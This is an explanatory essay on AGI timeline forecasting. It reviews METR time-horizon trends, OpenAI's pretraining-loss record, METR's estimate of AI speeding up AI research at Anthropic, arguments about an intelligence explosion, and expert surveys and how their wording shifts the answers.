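In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models had since reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months is a doubling every 4.2 months, but this comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

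Going from 27 hours to a work month of about 167 hours would take 2.6 doublings, or nine and a half months, ending in September 2027. A work year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away and would be reached in October 2028. The table also includes a forty-year career and two slower doubling times. Seven months is close to the average from 2019 to 2025, and twelve months would be a marked slowdown.

| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
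|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 | July 2029 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | July 2030 | February 2033 |
| Career (80,000 hours) | May 2030 | August 2033 | June 2038 |

All nine dates are extrapolated from the same starting horizon of 27 hours. METR's data can help someone choose a column but not a row, because the horizon needed depends on the work. A manager can often split a year's work into jobs of a few days, so a horizon of a month might be enough to automate a lot of it. Other jobs depend on things a person learns over several years, and even the horizon in the bottom row might be too short for those.

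The doubling time may also keep shrinking. People who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year project without learning much more, so beyond some point extra length may add little difficulty. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a work year in 17 months and a career in 25, and it would pass every finite length within 36. Forecasters call this superexponential growth. It makes the choice of row matter much less, but the date then depends heavily on the 10% figure, which nobody can measure precisely.

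### How good are the measurements?

The starting point is also uncertain, but this matters less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons after allowing for errors in the human times. METR had counted only successful human attempts, and including the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, which at the current pace would move every date by a little over four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, if METR used stronger professionals to time the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong as well, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

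Measurements of the longest horizons are the least reliable, because few tasks are hard enough to test the best models. METR (2026) had this problem in January, even after enlarging its set of tasks, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. Doing the same for fifty year-long tasks would take a hundred working years, so nobody is likely to measure a one-year horizon this way before AI reaches it.

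A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how much this noise matters. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers more than a year of progress at the current pace. The 27 hours METR reported in November is close to Cotra's original median, although the newer tasks are harder.

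Equal steps on the chart may not be equally difficult, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that each doubling in a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This can't explain much of the growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed half an hour by then. But there could be another easy or difficult stretch among tasks too long for anyone to have tested.

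Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such charts on similar grounds. Claiming that AI is improving exponentially requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. No measure of AI ability has this property. Task length comes closer than a test score, because an hour of work means something outside the test. But it measures human effort, and AI doesn't find tasks difficult for the same reasons people do.

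### The AI Futures Project looks for another finish line

The AI Futures Project once called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. For their model's coding threshold, the Automated Coder, the project's forecasters chose the time horizon they thought such a system would have on METR's measure, then estimated how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon. Like Cotra's brain-based model, theirs projects the growth of effective compute and gives the date when it reaches the required amount.

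In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that this use of time horizons had "huge weaknesses". The required time horizon was unknown, and people disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, so their predictions differed vastly. Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and one, their favourite, based on how much AI speeds up coding.

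A simple version of the coding method has three inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made engineers twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI (the speed-up minus one) doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the threshold falls in May 2028.

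The new method's endpoint is easier to defend because it is less uncertain. Their full model puts it at 32 times instead of 20, and using that figure moves the date by less than four months. But the method's starting point, the current speed-up, is more uncertain. Kokotajlo thought it could be as low as 1.04 times, a figure from a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards. Using that figure and leaving the other inputs unchanged moves the date to the spring of 2030.

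All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since all three feed into the same model of how effective compute will grow, and an error there would affect every date. The forecasters then combined the methods, each with their own weights, and assumed that companies would go as fast as is technically feasible:

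| August 2026 forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three use the same model and much of the same evidence, but the gap between the early and late dates for each ranges from about three years to more than forty. The Automated Coder is an earlier threshold than AGI because it concerns only one kind of work. The group updated these forecasts again in November.

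### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Time horizons measure systems that have been through every stage of training, but another record covers pretraining alone. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a network to predict data, and that the other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. To let outsiders follow progress in pretraining, Pachocki published how well the company's models predict text they haven't seen.

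The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After reading the first three words, the model gives some probability to "chocolate" as the next one. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A lower loss means better predictions. The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts them into a typical (geometric mean) probability.

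| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss of 13 models on OpenAI's unpublished code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take over three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further drop in loss normally takes a larger increase in computation than the last.

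The record is good evidence that pretraining hasn't run out, though many people suspected in 2025 that it had. It is much weaker evidence for when AGI will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI gives a range for the next abilities but can't say what they will be. The loss also can't fall to zero, because nobody could predict every line of someone else's code, and the lowest possible value is unknown.

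Loss and ability can also change independently. Mowshowitz observed that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although reinforcement learning and longer reasoning made OpenAI's systems far more capable during those nearly three years. The reverse may have happened in 2026, when the trend in loss changed but the trends in two broader measures of ability, ECI and MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

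On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing his company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). That curve has been falling too. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but it leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds.

### Trends can bend

The steep fall in OpenAI's loss may have been a one-off. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the new rate partly reflects catching up, and a longer average is a better guide. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model behind the mathematical results of 2026, the loss fell by a little over 0.04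 a year. At that rate, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take between one and a half and two years. Toby Ord raised the possibility that the bend is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist makes a similar argument about ECI, Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, but someone who follows only the leading model sees two accelerations and might expect a third. Anthropic's may have come later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

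There is also a reason to expect a slowdown. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of companies' computing budgets, so companies could expand it much faster than the budgets grew. They can't keep doing that once it takes up a large share.

METR has replied to people who expect its curve to level off that an exponential fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that growth in horizons had shown no sign of slowing since. An S-shaped curve looks like an exponential at first, so fitting one before it bends can give almost any ceiling, depending on small differences in the data. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims the data already show a ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists. A forecaster who thinks a slowdown is likely should put more weight on the right-hand columns of the first table.

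### Work that a computer can't mark

METR's tasks come mostly from fields where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check.

METR's results support this concern. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

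In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap by comparing extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. For the best model available on 1 September, the extrapolation gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam's central estimates for real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter.

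Part of this gap may have little to do with task length. If more than a fifth of employees' requests are impossible, or leave out something the model needs to know, no system could succeed 80% of the time on tasks of any length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports other, much better figures from OpenAI, where agents finished 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, still well short of METR's 27 hours.

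A shorter horizon on real work makes the forecast dates later but doesn't necessarily change the growth rate. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, so at 3.6 months each, real work would be 25 months behind the benchmark. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Naam's more serious claim is that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated rate. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and a date based on the benchmark will be far too early. Four months of data is too little to establish a growth rate, so both sides should want to see the next year of data.

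### A speedboat on the Pacific

The software engineer Steve Newman accepts that AI is advancing fast, but doesn't think this means AGI is near. In *AI is Racing Forward*, which he wrote for Second Thoughts when OpenAI's first reasoning model was new, he compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific. He complains that people picture it as either a speedboat crossing a lake or a tired rower with a long way to go.

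Newman's main reason is that tests leave out work that nobody would think of giving to an AI, such as managing a class of eight-year-olds or finding out why a team is doing badly. He imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It looks ready to win everything until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent, worked with a teammate or touched another athlete. It turns out to follow fixed plans and can't react to anyone, and no number of medals in events like these would have revealed that.

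One reader replied that many of these examples are more about access to information than intelligence. An AI can't work out what is wrong with a team it knows nothing about, but it might do well if it could read the team's emails and messages. Another reader agreed that the untested work makes timelines hard to predict, but didn't think it showed that AGI was far off. Newman concedes that his argument is only suggestive. He expected AI to need more breakthroughs like the training method behind that first reasoning model, but developers have since got much further by extending that method.

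His picture of a boat crossing an ocean also assumes that the boat's speed stays the same. On METR's scale, a forty-year career is about 3,000 times as long as 27 hours, but that is only eleven and a half doublings, which would take a few years if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every few months. The forecast has a much more serious problem if the missing abilities aren't on the scale at all, as with the robot athlete, because no number of doublings in the length of software tasks would then produce them.

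## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

An unknown amount of work may still remain before AGI, but researchers may get through it much faster if AI systems take over part of the research that improves AI.

Suppose AGI needs ten more years of research at the pace of a few years ago. At twice that pace, the work takes five years. If the pace starts at double and then doubles again every year, it takes a little over two years. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of work, and for a pace that starts at double and rises by 20% a year.

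| Research left, in years at the old pace | Constant double pace | Double pace, rising 20% a year | Double pace, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 5 years | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 40 | 20 years | 8.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 100 | 50 years | 12.7 years | 5.2 years |

Suppose a forecaster can't tell whether AGI is 5 or 100 years of research away at the old pace, a factor of 20. If AI doubles the pace and it stays there, both waits are halved, so they still differ by a factor of 20. But if the pace then keeps doubling every year, the longest wait is only about three and a half times the shortest. The forecaster could then expect AGI within about five years while having little idea how much research remains.

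The figures in the table apply only if AI speeds up every part of the work. Suppose four of the ten years are spent on something AI can't speed up, such as building power stations. Doubling the pace of the rest would then reduce the total to seven years, and the total couldn't fall below four however much AI sped up the rest.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the most detailed measurement of the current pace, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from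 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal records of test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

Most of the public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. A METR chart, reproduced in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), shows Anthropic's models gaining about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year after that. METR puts the new rate at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR included models that Anthropic never released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without those models, someone could argue that the scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then rose at the old rate.

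The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficult the test questions are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times.

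METR's headline figure is therefore a judgement that also draws on interviews and confidential data. Most of the team settled on about 2 times, but said 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

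The 80% figure is even less certain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it was due to AI.

### What could bias the estimate

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main conclusion. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment, but it relies on companies for access and acknowledged that it could lose some of that access by criticising the redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

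It isn't clear whether these pressures would raise or lower the figure. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position might want to appear to be moving fast. But in August Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up from AI was "not yet by a factor of 2".

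Anthropic's slow progress before late 2025 is a more definite source of bias, because it makes the later increase look larger. Part of the increase may also have been Anthropic catching up on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI linked an earlier acceleration across the industry to reasoning models, so a steeper trend doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research. In the spring, Todd considered the catch-up explanation less plausible than others, such as a larger model, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The strong unreleased models that followed make a one-off jump less likely, but they don't show why progress stayed fast.

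### Why double the progress takes more than double the work

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who had no part in METR's assessment, shows how this could be true even if progress has only doubled.

Cotra's calculation starts from effective compute, which grows through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth. If total growth has to rise from two units to four and training compute still adds one, better algorithms must add three, so they have to improve three times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

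Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, speeding up research two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner, so the increase in labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that the increase needed is roughly tenfold, close to what the staff reported.

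This agreement only weakly supports either number. Squaring magnifies errors, so on the same assumptions METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times becomes a labour gain of about 2.6 to 25 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR (2025), a trial from early that year, experienced programmers felt faster with AI but took 19% longer. In METR (2026), a survey from May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the increase in the *value* of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

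### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues reported a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, based on METR's figures. (Taking 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) This put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, which many readers thought extreme.

They then asked when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, with a 50% chance before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The second threshold is much closer to AGI, since the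 first concerns only one profession.

They tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
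| Extend the growth in the speed-up gained per benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, assuming that AI research feeds on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

Most of these dates are close together, but the methods behind them are far from independent. They rely on information about a single company, and several start from the 1.7 estimate. The same multiplicative calculation gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end, and at 1.2 there would be much less reason to move the forecast. A speed-up of 1.7 so soon was also very unlikely under the group's model, which is evidence against the model but also a reason to doubt the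 measurement. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They said their modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would undermine the main conclusions, and invited corrections. They tried to explain why their August model had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusion.

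### Chips and harder ideas

METR ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training computing power as the cause of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the computing power used for experiments. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli estimates that after accounting for this extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls to less than half.

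His calculation uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applied to METR's 80%, that would leave AI with 44%. Separating labour from compute matters for a forecast because a company can copy an AI researcher at once but has to buy, build and power more chips. One could still credit AI with compute's share, because AI made the extra experiments worth running.

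Whether AI can keep speeding up AI research also depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose the next doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months, and each doubling lets AI do research twice as fast. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the one before, the first three take 12, 9 and just under 7 months, and any number of doublings would fit into four years, which would be an explosion. If each needs three times as much work, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though the AI doing the research keeps improving.

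A shortage of chips makes an explosion harder. In Cotra's square-root model, doubling the labour without adding experiment compute raises the pace only 1.41 times. The faster of the two sequences then becomes 12, 12.7 and 13.5 months, so there is no explosion. In reality, new chips will add some speed, but they would have to arrive at an ever faster rate to keep up with self-improving software.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's view deserves some weight because it had seen internal data on this, but the details are redacted. A year without a bottleneck could be enough to reach an automated researcher, but METR's finding is much weaker evidence that the acceleration would then continue through many doublings.

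### Writing code and choosing what to try

Anthropic's staff now produce about eight times as much code as before. If writing code used to take half of a researcher's time, this would make the researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive overall under one standard economic model, according to a July note by METR (2026). The rest of the job includes deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

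AI appears to be weaker at that part. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". The models that Epoch AI tested on its own work had a similar weakness.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that good judgement may matter less than it seems. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but AI companies mainly want recipes that train better models, and they can measure whether a recipe works. Much of the progress could therefore come from combining known ideas and testing them persistently, which AI already does well in mathematics. As an example, Patel cites his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because important parts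 of it were already known. Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, since researchers in 2015 could have combined many other known ideas. But an AI system with enough chips to test a great many combinations doesn't need to guess right the first time.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that the hard part is finding a measure that captures real progress and that a system can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that researchers already have several, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods which improve one measure often help elsewhere, as the transformer did after being developed for translation. This is a good answer for pretraining, but it is less convincing for management or scientific judgement, where models could improve on every available measure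 and still lack something that nobody has found a way to score.

### Ord's reasons to expect no explosion

Toby Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. He explained why to Wiblin in July, four months before METR's report. His main reason is that current models haven't shown they can produce the rare ideas that AGI may depend on, such as connectionism, the view that intelligence can come from networks of simple units. METR's finding of faster progress on well-specified tasks is only weak evidence against his view, because he expected models to be good at steady improvement. The finding matters more if steady improvement alone is enough to reach AGI.

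He also suspects that people overestimate how much AI helps. A researcher who hands over a four-hour task misses what they would have learned by doing it, and AI can't speed up the thinking people do during sleep and breaks. These limits slow a team of people with AI assistants, but they would stop mattering once AI could do the research alone.

Ord's last point, which would apply even after an intelligence explosion, is that a superintelligence trained in a data centre would be like a brilliant graduate who has never held a job. It would be the best applicant for any entry-level post but wouldn't yet know how a particular company works or how to handle a crisis there. Ord thinks reaching a senior level could take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could shorten this by pooling their experience, but they can't learn from events that haven't happened yet. So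 even if the forecasts of an automated researcher in 2027 are right, AI that matches experienced people at nearly all cognitive work could arrive years later.

### Patel and Erdil

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's sudden success in mathematics was the main thing that changed his mind, and he cites METR's report as evidence that AI research is already speeding up.

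Two weeks later, Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind. In the discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives 2040 as the median date for full automation. That is much earlier than in the 2023 dialogue, where Erdil's median for the easier target of automating remote jobs was 40 years away.

Part of the ten-year gap between Patel and Erdil comes from their different thresholds, since full automation includes physical work and Patel is forecasting only expertise. They also disagree about what happens once AI can do AI research. Patel thinks it would make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that the resulting systems would soon be good at everything else. This requires better software to keep producing large gains from a limited supply of chips and data. Erdil gives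 only a 10 to 20% chance that this feedback loop will run for many orders of magnitude within the next three years, because he finds the evidence too thin. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. How much new real-world data AI will need is also in dispute. Kokotajlo expects AI's slow learning from examples to "melt away" as research accelerates, and Patel argues that AI researchers can produce most of the necessary improvements in data themselves. If either is wrong, AI could become excellent at research that a computer can check and still be slow to master other jobs.

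Patel reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. If that were the same event as full automation, the two figures would imply a chance of about 11% a year until then and about 4% a year from 2029 to 2040. On this view, if no explosion happens before 2029, the wait could be long.

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that year's AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and its robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

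## Surveys of experts and what their disagreement implies

Kokotajlo and Erdil have both spent years forecasting AI and still disagree by more than a decade. Surveys collect the views of hundreds or thousands of people who know the field, most of whom aren't forecasters. Statements about what "experts" expect usually come from these surveys, but the main surveys all predate the advances of late 2026.

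### What the surveys found

The longest-running survey is of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, which had 352 respondents, 21% of those contacted. The second, in 2022, had 738, and the third, which Grace and colleagues ran in the autumn of 2023, had 2,778. Respondents in each round estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the first round, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third. The date moved one year earlier in the six years to 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

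Katja Grace has also run a newer survey round. In July 2025 she wrote that results from 2024 "should be out soon", in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), but the blog of her organisation, AI Impacts, listed none by January 2026.

Grace and colleagues asked each person for three points, such as the years by which they thought the chance of AGI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, then fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average can describe a view that nobody holds. If half the respondents were sure of 2030 and the other half were sure of 2100, it would show a 50% chance of AGI by any year in between. Surveying more people makes the average more precise but doesn't bring opinions closer together. The 2023 survey had a larger sample than the 2022 one, but the individual forecasts were still very far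 apart.

In the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents said scaling was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. "Unlikely" is a mild word, meaning a 10 to 40% chance in Grace and colleagues' survey, yet people often quote the figure as a verdict that the current paradigm will fail. If the 76% gave scaling an average chance of 20% and everyone else gave it 70%, the overall average would be 32%. The AAAI survey's wording also leaves unclear whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning count as scaling or as something new.

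The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have done exceptionally well at predicting world events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The round defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before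 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

Headlines can easily leave out the condition that AGI comes this century. If AGI has an 80% chance of coming this century, and a 50% chance of coming by 2050 if it does, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The same calculation gives 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls between the two dates, at around 2057. This is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

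*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, asks when a single AI system will meet four conditions. One is that it can hold a two-hour conversation without giving itself away to judges who ask difficult questions. Anyone can submit a forecast. In February 2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The median was September 2032 in a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved on 15 March.

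| Who and when | What has to happen | Early date | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 10% by 2027 | 2047 |
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 10% by 2037 | 2116 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | One system meets four conditions | 25% by 2029 | 2033 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats strong professionals at all desk jobs | 25% by 2039, if before 2100 | 2050, if before 2100 |

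Even the newest survey in the table predates the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis.

Surveys usually ask for a number, but in Vael Gates's 97 interviews from February and March 2022, researchers could answer however they liked. Three-quarters said at some point that humanity would eventually build AGI. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, while 28% were very unsure and gave a wide range. The figures add up to 118% because some people gave more than one answer during the interview. Someone who says 50 years at the start and 200 at the end probably had no settled forecast and was working one out while talking. The wording of a survey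 question can easily influence such answers, even if nobody intends it to.

### How wording moves the answer

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to different versions of their questions, so the groups should have held similar views on average. Yet the median forecast from those asked about occupations was 69 years later than the median from those asked about tasks. The gap was more than sixty years in all three rounds, so chance variation in one sample doesn't explain it.

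The two versions differed in more than the key word. Only the task version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation version first asked when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then asked for a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of a job that is hard to automate, people may have found complete automation harder to imagine. The mention of jobs may also have led some people to think of physical work, or to estimate when employers would adopt the machines, although both versions told them not to consider adoption. The most common suggestions for the last jobs to be automated were in computing and mathematics, the fields where AI has since been strongest.

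The wording had much less effect on the early dates. Respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027 when asked about tasks and by 2037 when asked about occupations, a gap of only ten years. A planner who cares mainly about whether AGI could come soon can therefore rely on these surveys somewhat more than one who needs a median date.

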